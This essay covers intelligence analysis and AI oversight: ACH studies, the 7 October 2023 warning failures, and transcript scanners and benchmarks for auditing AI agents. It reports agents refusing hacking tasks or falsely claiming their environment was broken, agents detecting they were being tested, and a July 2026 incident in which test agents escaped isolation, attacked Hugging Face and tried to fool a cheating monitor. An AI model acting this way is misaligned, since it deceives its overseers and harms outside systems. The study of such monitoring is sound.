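Later reviewers found only six experiments on ACH. They concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may do harm, though parts of it may be useful. An overlapping group of researchers produced much of this critical work, but the studies by Whitesmith and by Maegherman had similar results. Mandel and colleagues describe a "nothing to lose" attitude among the officials who promote the techniques. The experiments give agencies good reason to doubt that the time spent on ACH is harmless, though they do not prove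 that ACH makes analysts worse. Many of the analysts who spoke to Artner and colleagues thought structured techniques took too long for urgent work.

### Language models and structured techniques

A language model can fill in a large matrix quickly, which removes the complaint about time. *Before the Action* (2026) tests whether models propose better hypotheses when they can use structured techniques. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, worked on 988 cases under two conditions. In one, the model wrote its hypotheses directly. In the other, it could choose and carry out a sequence of techniques from a library of twelve, including ACH, structured brainstorming and building a chronology. The comparison is far larger than any experiment with human analysts. But each model chooses its own combination, so a difference between the two conditions would not show what ACH contributed.

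A model that fills in an ACH matrix quickly may still score it inconsistently. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compared fourteen leading models on data analysis, first under neutral conditions and then under pressure towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most easily pushed to a different answer. The study did not use structured techniques, but its findings matter for ACH, which depends on treating every hypothesis the same way. If an investigator's wording shows which explanation she prefers, a capable model could score hundreds of cells in favour of that explanation and produce a table that looks impartial. Averaging repeated runs would reduce random variation but not this bias.

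Other designers leave the judgment with the analyst. In *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst writes two competing five-year forecasts as arguments, and a language model helps compare each with a collection of documents. The designers tested the system through worked examples and expert comments, but did not measure whether its users reached better conclusions.

### Where the techniques meet data overload

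The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* describes ACH as highly effective when there is a large amount of data to evaluate, but Mandel and colleagues note that it cites no evidence for this. In the controlled experiments, the researchers supplied the evidence, 12 items in Zuma and 60 in the USS Iowa study, so none tested analysts who had to find the evidence themselves. ACH also takes much more work as the number of items grows. Rating 500 reports against five hypotheses takes 2,500 judgments, or more than five eight-hour days at a minute each.

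Most structured techniques start after someone has selected the evidence, so they help mainly with sensemaking. They might have helped the CIA officer who, in May 2001, reread the cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi with Southeast Asia in mind, since a key assumptions check is meant to expose that kind of fixed expectation.

These techniques would have done less for the analyst in the Ariane study who wrote off the Cluster satellites. A matrix built on that analyst's two outdated reports would have favoured the wrong answer and made it look better supported. Only the second step of ACH, in which the analyst asks what else should be visible if a hypothesis is true, could have helped. An analyst who asked what evidence a decision to rebuild would produce might have searched for later news.

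Indicator lists come closest to dealing with overload, because analysts write them before the material arrives and can use them to decide what to read. The 9/11 Commission regretted that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not drawn up such a list for attacks using hijacked aircraft as weapons. One indicator it suggested was a suspected terrorist training to fly large jets. An analyst with that list would have had a reason to connect the Phoenix memo with the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, but someone at the Center would first have had to take that kind of attack seriously enough to write the list.

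## The warnings before 7 October 2023

Israeli intelligence had obtained the attackers' plan before the attack, and the plan was better than an indicator list. On the morning of 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through Israel's high-tech border fence, killed more than 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

No independent commission has yet investigated the failure. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) investigated itself and presented its findings in February 2025, but released only a summary, according to PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7*. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published a summary of its own inquiry a few days later. A committee under Sami Turgeman, a reserve general, then reviewed 25 of the IDF's inquiries. The other public information comes from journalists, who drew on officers' briefings about these inquiries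 and on leaked documents and emails.

### The plan and the people who believed it

Israeli officials had a Hamas battle plan of about 40 pages more than a year before the attack, Bergman and Goldman reported in the New York Times investigation *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*. The plan became known as "Jericho Wall". According to DW, it called for taking hostages and for a surprise assault on the Gaza Division, the Israeli force stationed around the territory.

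The IDF's own inquiry confirmed that military intelligence obtained Hamas's plan in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Israeli planners thought Hamas could invade at eight points along the border at most, but it had more than 60 routes. The Shin Bet had known of a raid plan since 2018, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In its summary, which Arab News quotes, the service admitted that it had not treated the plan as an "actionable threat".

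The plan also failed to reach some of the people who needed it. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that Herzi Halevi, the IDF's chief of staff, learned of it only after the attack.

Some junior staff took the plan seriously. After a Hamas exercise, an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, noticed that the fighters had used the Quran quotation at the top of the document. The analyst warned that Hamas was building the capacity to carry out the plan. The Jerusalem Post reported that a colonel called the exercise "totally imaginative" and recommended waiting patiently. Other colleagues supported the analyst, and one wrote that a scenario on the southern front had also seemed imaginary fifty years earlier, before the Yom Kippur War.

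The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, quotes an email in which a Unit 8200 sergeant it calls "V" told the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior officers that Hamas had practised the plan and that it was no longer only on paper. The division's intelligence officer at the time of the attack had firmly rejected the raid scenario, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*.

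Soldiers who watched the border for the IDF also saw preparations. The Turgeman committee acknowledged that these observers had identified signs of enemy activity well before the war, Israel National News reported. The committee's published summary does not trace who received their reports or what happened to them. IDA argues that the analysts and observers had already made the connections, but their leaders refused to accept them.

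### The last night

At least five warning signs reached military intelligence and Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza, during the night of 6 to 7 October. Dozens of SIM cards became active across Gaza. Rocket units moved in unusual ways, anti-tank units changed their deployment, and senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously. Intelligence also detected Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military chief, entering an underground emergency shelter. *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that military censors cleared the details about Deif and the anti-tank units only in 2026.

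Officers found a plausible explanation for each sign. Similar things had happened before, and a leak from a cabinet meeting the previous week had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders, so the leaders could have been taking precautions. The Shin Bet counted 45 SIM cards and discounted them because it had seen a similar number a year earlier. Bergman and Robovitch (2026) reported in *In Hindsight, You Understand How Crazy That Moment Was*, a Hebrew investigation of Hamas's deception, that 100 cards had come on in Gaza on Yom Kippur 2022 and no attack followed.

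Hamas had organised riots at the fence on Fridays that summer, but the border was calm on Friday 6 October. A duty intelligence officer told investigators there had been nothing to put in the daily report, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, the fullest press account of the IDF's inquiry into that night. Some commanders brought their children to spend the holiday on base. American analysts had found the radio silence of Japan's carriers similarly reassuring in 1941.

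Halevi assessed the situation overnight with the head of Southern Command and the head of operations. Southern Command planned more aerial surveillance for the next day, but the generals did not raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division. The attackers killed 157 of them. Israel National News reported that at 4:30 a.m., two hours before the assault, the head of operations repeated his instructions and stressed the need to protect intelligence sources. Officers feared that visible preparations would show Hamas that Israel had detected its activity. The IDF's investigators later concluded that the army could have raised its readiness without exposing any source.

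They also found that an alert would probably have gone out if a single authority had had all the information. The air force commander received no briefing. His officers had passed reports of irregular activity to military intelligence, which did not tell them about the suspicious signals it had, according to Israel Hayom's *How the Israeli Air Force caught completely off guard by Hamas* (2025).

| What Israel held | How officials read it | Where it stopped | Basis |
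|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas's attack plan | Beyond Hamas's ability | Below the chief of staff | Official findings; the press for its length |
| The Unit 8200 analyst's warning | Imaginative | With a colonel | Press reports of emails |
| The border observers' reports | Not public | Not public | Official finding, in outline only |
| Five signs on the last night | Each explained separately | At the overnight assessments | Official findings |
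| The air force's observations | Inconclusive | With military intelligence | Press, from an unnamed source |
| The Shin Bet's warning that night | Worth a warning, but not of a large raid | Before it became an order | Official finding |

### Five signs, one at a time

Officers who judge each warning sign separately can underestimate the chance of an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 1,000, and that each of five signs is four times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance to only about 0.4 percent, so an officer who considers the signs one at a time can dismiss all five. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, which raises the chance to about 51 percent.

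The officers' explanation implied that the signs were not independent, since fear of assassination could produce all of them at once. If an attack would certainly produce the five signs, and assassination scares also produce them on ten nights a year, the chance of an attack on a night with all five is about 3.5 percent. The officers would then be right to think an attack unlikely, but the risk would still be 35 times higher than usual, which might well justify waking the soldiers on the border.

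*Secret Hamas records given to 'Post' expose covert deception plan* (Bob, 2026) describes a Hamas document dated 13 September 2022 that proposed creating more of these scares by repeatedly calling up elite fighters, so that Israel could no longer identify the moment of attack. The document also recommended more frequent drills and more border visits by senior commanders. In the example, if there were forty scares a year instead of ten, the same five signs would indicate about a 0.9 percent chance of an attack. The document supports the view that Hamas deceived Israel deliberately, but it came from IDF intelligence, which has an interest in showing how skilful the deception was.

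### The belief that Hamas was deterred

According to an English summary the military gave NPR for *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the IDF had wrongly assumed that Hamas neither wanted a large-scale war nor was preparing for one. Officers thought that the 2021 war had deterred the group and that better living conditions in Gaza would keep it quiet.

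Israel's defences depended on the belief that Hamas would not start a war. The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* explains that Israel had designed the border fence to handle riots and delay small raids, not to stop an invasion. The IDF trusted the fence enough to reduce the number of troops behind it, because it expected intelligence to give early warning of anything larger. But the intelligence staff responsible for that warning did not expect Hamas to start a war.

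Hamas's conduct seemed to confirm the belief. It stood aside when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, even though this made it look weak. In January 2023 its small inner military council agreed to postpone minor clashes until "the big project", its code name for the attack. Bergman and Robovitch reported that Israeli military intelligence did not have the council's minutes at the time, and that troops captured some of them only during the war. Walla's *Hamas's Deception Plan* (2026), an account of a study of captured documents, reports that Hamas also tried to appear more interested in an economic arrangement than in fighting.

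The belief was widespread but not universal. The Turgeman committee noted that senior officers had warned in 2023 that Israel's deterrence was weakening. In a second article, *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions* (2026), Bergman and Robovitch reported that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had concluded that Hamas was not deterred.

### The precedent of 1973

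Israelis immediately compared the attack with the Yom Kippur War, when Egypt and Syria surprised the country on 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission, a state inquiry led by the president of the Supreme Court, blamed that surprise largely on military intelligence's attachment to a belief later called "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts saw the Egyptian army massing at the Suez Canal and explained it as an exercise.

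The Center for Israel Education lists six findings from the IDF's inquiry and notes that the Agranat Commission had reached three of them about the 1973 war: Israel had underestimated the enemy, missed warning signs and been unprepared to fight. Military intelligence set up an office for devil's advocacy after that war, but the IDF found no meaningful attempt to question its view of Gaza in the years before 2023.

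Evidence could have overturned the conception of 1973 more easily than the belief about Hamas. The conception set a definite condition for war, and it failed when President Sadat decided to fight a limited war without the aircraft. An analyst could at least have looked for signs of that decision. The belief about Hamas concerned what its leaders wanted, and almost any behaviour fitted it. Quiet could be taken as a sign that deterrence was working, and a noisy drill as bluster. Heuer's vague hypothesis of "some minor terrorist actions" was hard to disprove for the same reason.

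### Too much data, too much technology, or a fixed idea

The evidence that analysts were overwhelmed is weak. The IDF's investigators found that the abundance of information had blurred the line between the units that collected intelligence and the teams that analysed it. They also criticised a habit of working remotely over encrypted systems, which had led intelligence centres to pass material along instead of analysing it. But none of the important items is known to have gone unread. Officers read and discussed the plan, a colonel answered the analyst, and the five signs reached senior generals within hours.

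There is a better case that Israel relied too much on technology, though this mostly harmed its collection of intelligence. According to Ynetnews, the Shin Bet admitted that sensors had not made up for the weakening of its informant network, which a failed operation in 2018 had badly damaged. Unit 8200 concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and deliberately did not follow lower-ranking commanders, so it missed the briefings that spread from dozens of men to thousands. Israel National News reported that Roni Numa, the reserve general investigating how the IDF handled "Jericho Wall", said in July 2026 he was shocked that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. This is the most direct official criticism of a tool for processing intelligence, but Numa did not point to a warning that the software had lost.

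The Turgeman committee concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence, and that professional analysis of the high-quality material Israel already had could have prompted an alert. Better collection might still have made the threat unmistakable. The committee's finding supports the second explanation, that people noticed the signals and explained them away. The officers' accounts of the last night also support it, because the officers gave reasons for discounting the signs rather than saying they had not seen them.

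This explanation also needs some caution, because hindsight bias makes the analyst's emails look decisive, and the public has not seen the warnings from the same years that came to nothing. A shared false belief is also a convenient finding for an organisation investigating itself, because it spreads the blame. Access still mattered, because Halevi, the chief of staff, had to interpret rocket units, anti-tank units and a hidden commander without knowing the plan, which would have given him a reason to see them as parts of one operation.

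### Promised changes and disputed accounts

After receiving the Turgeman report, the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered commanders to study its findings in their training. The committee recommended preparing for surprise war and making early warning the top priority of intelligence reform. According to Israel National News, the IDF plans to strengthen intelligence as a profession and to regulate how the Intelligence Directorate works. The IDF's own inquiry called for a mechanism to question strategic and intelligence assumptions, much as the reformers of the 1970s had. These are mostly commitments, and outsiders cannot yet judge whether an analyst like the one in Unit 8200 would now be taken more seriously.

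Critics question whether the military could investigate itself fairly. Shoval (2025) wrote in *The verdict is clear* that the IDF's 77 investigations read more like a defence statement and that the chief of staff was in effect examining his own conduct. The Turgeman committee rated a few of the inquiries it reviewed as unsatisfactory and said that nobody had properly examined the handling of "Jericho Wall". *Between accountability and absurdity*, an opinion article in Ynetnews, criticised the committee for publishing little and delivering its conclusions about responsibility orally.

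In November 2025, Zamir appointed Numa to lead a new inquiry into the plan, Fabian reported in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*. The Jerusalem Post had noted that the inquiry might have to examine Zamir himself, who led Southern Command when Israel uncovered one of Hamas's raid plans. Numa's team was still working in July 2026.

Politicians and the security services also blame each other. The Shin Bet said the government's policy of buying quiet had allowed Hamas to arm. The office of Benjamin Netanyahu, who was prime minister during the attack, replied that the head of the Shin Bet should have woken him the night before the attack. In 2026 Netanyahu published a 55-page version of events. Bergman and Robovitch disputed it point by point and reported that, contrary to his account, he had received "Jericho Wall".

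The state comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, tried to provide an outside account. In June 2026 he said he had resisted pressure to leave the chapter on responsibility out of his reports, according to Arutz Sheva's *State Comptroller* (2026). Five days later the High Court ruled that he had exceeded his authority in handling the reports, as Arutz Sheva's *The Investigation of the 7 October Failures* (2026) describes.

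On 25 November 2026 Israel's new parliament voted 65 to 50 to advance a bill creating a state commission of inquiry, the kind of body that investigated the 1973 war. The commission would have five members and would have to publish an interim report within a year. The bill must pass three more readings to become law, according to the Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

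## Language models as readers of intelligence files and agent transcripts

People still had to read the text produced by the speech-to-text software that Roni Numa criticised in Israel's listening units. A language model can do part of this reading by translating or summarising a document, answering questions about it, or judging whether it fits a description. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, intelligence agencies began to use such models on their files, and people who test AI agents began to use them on transcripts.

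### What the agencies say they do

Fortune (2024) quoted Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, who thought generative AI was mostly useful as an assistant for finding "the needle in the needle stack". The CIA already used older kinds of AI to translate documents and to alert analysts to events outside working hours. The alerts could not describe classified events, so they only told analysts to come in and look. Officials insisted that the new models would not replace analysts.

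Two years later, in April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described larger plans. He said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their prose, compare drafts with the agency's standards and spot trends, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also said the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no human took part in writing it. Defense One doesn't give the report's subject or any measure of its accuracy. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reported that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, in areas including data processing and translation.

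The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, uses AI to sift millions of detections a day. Much of that work is image recognition, which does not need a language model. But in May 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had also begun to train leading commercial models on its own past reports (MeriTalk, 2025). Products that AI makes alone carry a standard notice that no human hands have touched them. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.

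The NSA's head of cybersecurity said that AI tools could speed up work that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). Less detail is public about Britain's agencies, although Semafor reported that MI6 was already using AI in 2024.

Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's own journal, lists the rapid filtering of large datasets among the tasks that suit the models. She also notes that they generate hypotheses and summaries, which only people used to do. Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence itself as delegation in *AI and expertise*, from the same journal, because policymakers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them. An analyst who relies on a model's summary delegates the work a second time, which puts the policymaker two steps away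 from the documents.

### REASON and the trials with analysts

The most ambitious public attempt to help analysts with evidence is REASON, a programme of IARPA, the research agency in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) illustrates the programme's purpose with the case of "Curveball", the fabricator who supplied virtually all the American intelligence about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants. Agencies discounted or ignored contrary evidence and did not tell policymakers what they knew about his fabrications.

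REASON's software is meant to work like a grammar checker. While an analyst drafts a report, it suggests evidence the analyst has not considered, including contrary evidence, and points out weak reasoning, but it does not write the report. Patterson and colleagues asked for something close to this in 2001, a tool that brings important items to analysts who do not know to ask for them. A language model filling in an ACH matrix does not do this, because the matrix starts from evidence the analyst already has. Curveball is a harder case than IARPA's account implies, though, because some officials had the contrary evidence and discounted it, and a software suggestion is easy to discount too.

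IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on its REASON programme and to have an independent team test whether it led to better reports. The programme's public page lists aims but no results.

Trials with intelligence analysts have mostly measured whether they like a tool. *SmartBook* (2023) tested software that drafts situation reports from news, with ten intelligence analysts and two Canadian government decision-makers. Seven of the ten analysts strongly agreed that most of their colleagues would learn it very quickly, and eight strongly disagreed that it was difficult to use. Like the soldiers' preference for Palantir, these ratings are little evidence that the analysts' conclusions improved.

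The best controlled evidence comes from a related job, in which security analysts search suspicious emails, most of them harmless, for attempts to steal passwords. In Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), some analysts worked with an AI agent that had already judged the emails, and others worked without it. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. They also spent 53 percent more time on each malicious email than the control group, so they were not simply accepting the agent's judgment that an email was malicious.

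Analysts were much less sceptical when the agent cleared an email. The researchers saw little benefit in having analysts review cleared emails, because they would probably agree with the agent. An attack that the agent missed was therefore likely to get past the analyst as well. Microsoft was testing its own product, and deceptive emails are far more common and easier to check than plots. But the trial measured a pattern that intelligence agencies should expect, in which people check the cases a machine flags more carefully than the ones it doesn't.

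### Seven stages with Inspect Scout

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and the software group Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, a free tool that can run scanners over thousands of transcripts at once. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes scanners that look for things such as refusals, calls to nonexistent tools, and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues set out seven stages for using the tool and applied them to a real problem. They had run agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, ten times each, and the scores were lower than they expected.

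1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the scores.
2. Prepare a database. They gathered transcripts from several hacking evaluations and removed incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Explore the transcripts, partly by hand. In some low-scoring runs, the agent had declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases, but models also refused in other words.
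4. Refine the question. "Can we trust the scores?" became "Are agents failing because they refuse?", which a scanner can check.
5. Develop the scanner. A language model reads each whole transcript and chooses one of four labels: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, or a persistent refusal in which it never tries. In early runs on 10 and then 20 transcripts, the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking puzzle instead of grading it, so the researchers rewrote its instructions.
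6. Validate the scanner against human labels, in this case on 400 transcripts.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun the attempts in which the agent refused.

The researchers found that refusals were probably affecting the scores. Anyone who read only the scores would have underestimated the models' hacking ability. During validation, the researchers found a second cause. Some agents gave up early, saying that the puzzle was unsolvable or that their computer environment was broken, so the researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include them. The failed word search repeated the mistake of the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, but the researchers noticed it because they had read some of the transcripts before deciding what to search for.

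In validation, the scanner labelled 99 percent of the transcripts correctly, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 out of 1 for whether a refusal had occurred. It may not do as well on other tasks, because a refusal is usually open, unlike an attempt to cheat. The human labels also came from a single researcher. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model but reports the scores for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced them. Dubois and colleagues say it is still an open question how large a validation sample should be and how much worse scanners get as transcripts get longer.

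Other teams have adopted the method. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that follows the seven stages and checks whether a model's final answer fits the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Its designers had to tell the scanner that an idea the model considered and then dropped is not a contradiction. Transect, a system by Pilditch and colleagues, uses Scout's scanners within one long run. It labels what the agent was doing at each point and links every label to the original turn, so a reviewer can trace the account back to the evidence.

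### Search, clustering and analysis plans in Docent

Scout relies on a person to decide what to look for. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, has a model do more of the exploration. A user asks a question, such as why an agent keeps failing a test, and a coding agent writes an analysis plan, which is a short program that the user can read and ask to have changed.

According to Transluce, a plan combines query steps and reading steps. A query step selects, counts or groups records by their stored data, such as the model's name or the score, and gives the same answer every time. A reading step sends text to a language model with a question. In a typical search, the first query selects 100 transcripts. A reading step then calls a model once per transcript to ask whether the agent tried to open files that do not exist and, if so, why. A second query gathers the answers into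 one list, and a final model call groups them by cause. The user can have the program wait for approval before each reading step.

A plan can also compare two models. The query selects tasks on which one model does worse, and the reading step looks for the main differences between a failed and a successful run on the same task. Transluce used this method to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

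Docent helped reveal that error messages in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, showed the full path of the folder in which the test was running. The path contained the word "benchmark", so an agent that ran into an error could tell that it was in a test. Dubois and colleagues use the case to show why tool outputs are worth reading, since the agents' own messages would not have revealed this clue. A model may behave better when it knows it is being tested, which makes a low rate of harmful behaviour harder to interpret.

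How a plan divides the reading affects what it can find. In the typical search, each call sees one transcript, and the final call sees only the earlier calls' outputs. If two agents each do something that looks harmless alone, those outputs may leave out the details that would connect them. The Israeli officers who explained away five warning signs one at a time had the same difficulty. A query can put several transcripts into one call, but someone has to know which transcripts belong together. An analysis agent can work this out by choosing each query based on the results of the last, as METR's did after the July 2026 break-in.

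### How often models find the fault

Researchers measure how well models read transcripts by having people mark the errors in a collection and comparing a model's answers with the marks. One such benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), contains 148 transcripts with 841 marked errors in 21 categories. Most of the transcripts come from agents doing research to answer general questions, and 31 much longer ones come from agents repairing software.

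*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest scores. It compares a judge that reads each transcript once with the paper's own system, Sauron, in which one model searches the transcript and makes claims about it, and a separate check compares each claim with the passage it cites. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Share of marked errors found | Research transcripts (117) | Software transcripts (31) |
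|---|---|---|
| Right place, single reading | 55% | 21% |
| Right place, Sauron | 73% | 43% |
| Right place and right category, single reading | 22% | 4% |
| Right place and right category, Sauron | 44% | 10% |

Scores from different studies of TRAIL may not be comparable. Sanayei and colleagues define accuracy as the share of the marked errors that a system finds, which is recall. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of a system's reported errors that match a marked one, which is precision. A system that reported a single, obvious error in each transcript could have very high precision but low recall.

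Sauron did far better on faults that the researchers had planted. They built 637 pairs from the runs of a personal-assistant agent, each with one clean version and one containing a planted fault. Sauron caught 97 percent of the faulty versions and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the clean ones. This test was easier in one important respect, because Sauron could look at the files and accounts the agent had worked on as well as the transcript. That access mattered most when the agent's claims conflicted with what it had done. Two rival systems with the full transcript flagged the clean versions of these runs more often than the faulty ones.

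Even at Sauron's rates, most alarms would be false if faults were rare. If one run in 1,000 were faulty, only about one alarm in 22 would be real. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) conclude in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that automated monitors should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

They also found a case where a model reading transcripts did not help. Their agents served simulated airline and shop customers, and a run counted as a success only if the company's database ended up correct. A language model asked to judge the runs labeled 99 percent of them failures. Its stated confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance, since either kind of run could end with a polite handover to a human.

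The Who&When benchmark tests a more specific skill, which is identifying the agent that caused a failure and the step where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed by an algorithm and others by people, and recorded the responsible agent and step for each failure. The August 2026 scores in the following table come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

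| Share of failures | Designed by algorithm | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step, original 2025 result | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Exact step, August 2026 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Responsible agent, August 2026 | 71.2% | 63.8% |

Naming the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than finding the step that caused it. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the older model GPT-4o picked the right agent in 59.8 percent of failures in human-designed systems, but the right step in only 6.9 percent.

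Bakish and colleagues gained part of their improvement by organising the transcript before a model read it. On the raw text, Opus 5 found the exact step in 46.4 percent of the algorithm-designed cases. This rose to 48.8 percent when the researchers grouped each agent's consecutive steps together, without adding or removing anything. It reached 55.2 percent when the model had a map of which agent had reused whose work, which it could follow backwards from the failure while checking the original text. Weaker models gained far more from grouping alone, with Claude Sonnet 4 rising from 20.6 to 48.4 percent. Woods and colleagues argued in 1998 that organisation must come before selection for human readers, and these results are fairly direct evidence that organisation helps language models too.

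Some of the published accuracy may have little to do with reading the transcripts. In Naagarajan and Streif's collection, a rule that always names the last step as the decisive one is right 67 to 96 percent of the time. Most of those failures were agents giving up, which is by convention labeled near the end of the transcript. Among failures where the researchers could replay the run and confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Several published systems still beat simple rules like this on other collections, so such rules can't account for all of the published accuracy.

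Language models still struggle to diagnose failures in long software tasks. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), six leading models located the critical step in 13 to 23 percent of failures on SWE-Bench Pro, even though answers up to three steps before it also counted as correct. Many failures may have no critical step to find. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs, only 66 contained an action after which success was impossible. In the others the agent could still have recovered, much as the CIA and the FBI had several chances to return to Mihdhar and Hazmi before September 2001.

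### Why someone must read the unflagged transcripts

Benchmark transcripts come with their faults labeled, but an overseer with 10,000 new transcripts has no labels and must estimate how many faults a scanner misses. Suppose the scanner flags 200 transcripts. The overseer checks a random 50 of these and finds faults in 30. She then checks a random 200 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts and finds faults in two.

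| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 200 | 9,800 |
| Checked | 50 | 200 |
| Real cases among those checked | 30 (60%) | 2 (1%) |
| Estimated real cases in the whole pile | 120 | 98 |

The scanner has probably found 120 of about 218 cases, for an estimated recall of about 55 percent. The unflagged pile holds nearly as many cases as the flagged one, even though only about 1 percent of its contents are cases, because it is 49 times as large.

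The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two transcripts. A sample of 200 would include two or more cases about one time in forty if the unflagged pile held about 12, and two or fewer about one time in forty if it held about 349. With those limits, recall could be anywhere from about 26 percent (120 ÷ 469) to about 91 percent (120 ÷ 132). The 120 is also an estimate, based on 50 transcripts, which widens the range a little more.

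If the overseer had checked only the flagged transcripts, she would have learned that the scanner's precision was about 60 percent but nothing about its recall, because she would not know how many cases it had missed. Using this evidence to improve the scanner could make it worse. If she tightened its definition to remove the false alarms, precision would rise, but the scanner would also stop flagging any real cases that no longer fit, and nobody would read them. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend sampling both the transcripts a scanner flags and those it doesn't.

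Finding no cases among the 200 sampled transcripts would also leave recall uncertain. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the pile could still hold up to about 146 cases, and recall could be as low as 45 percent. If the overseer instead checked 2,000 unflagged transcripts and found 20 cases, the range would narrow to about 44 to 67 percent, but the additional 1,800 transcripts would take her 600 hours at twenty minutes each.

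An investigator can also look for missed transcripts in ways that take less reading than a random sample. If the scanner reports a confidence score, she can sample more heavily among the transcripts it nearly flagged and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. She can also run a second scanner that works differently, such as a word search alongside a language model, and read the transcripts on which the two disagree. Two scanners built on the same model may miss the same cases, as two human readers with the same expectations do. Of these checks, only the random sample does not depend on the scanners.

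The results still depend on who reads the sample. Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with human labels on 2,586 criteria, and in all but three the dispute was about how to read the criterion, not about what the agent had done. Such disputes matter a great deal when the sample contains so few cases. If a second reviewer decided that one of the overseer's two missed cases did not count, the estimated number of missed cases would fall from 98 to 49, and estimated recall would rise from 55 to 71 percent.

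## The July 2026 agent attack, reconstructed from its records

In the summer of 2026, three outside investigators had to use scanners and analysis agents on a real incident, with little time and no known answers to check their results against. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack on ExploitGym, a set of 898 puzzles. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but in July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and agents broke into part of its production systems.

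*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that, days before the attack, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any puzzle. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

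### Six days on site

On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. It first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice after they reported gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the inquiry |
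|---|---|---|
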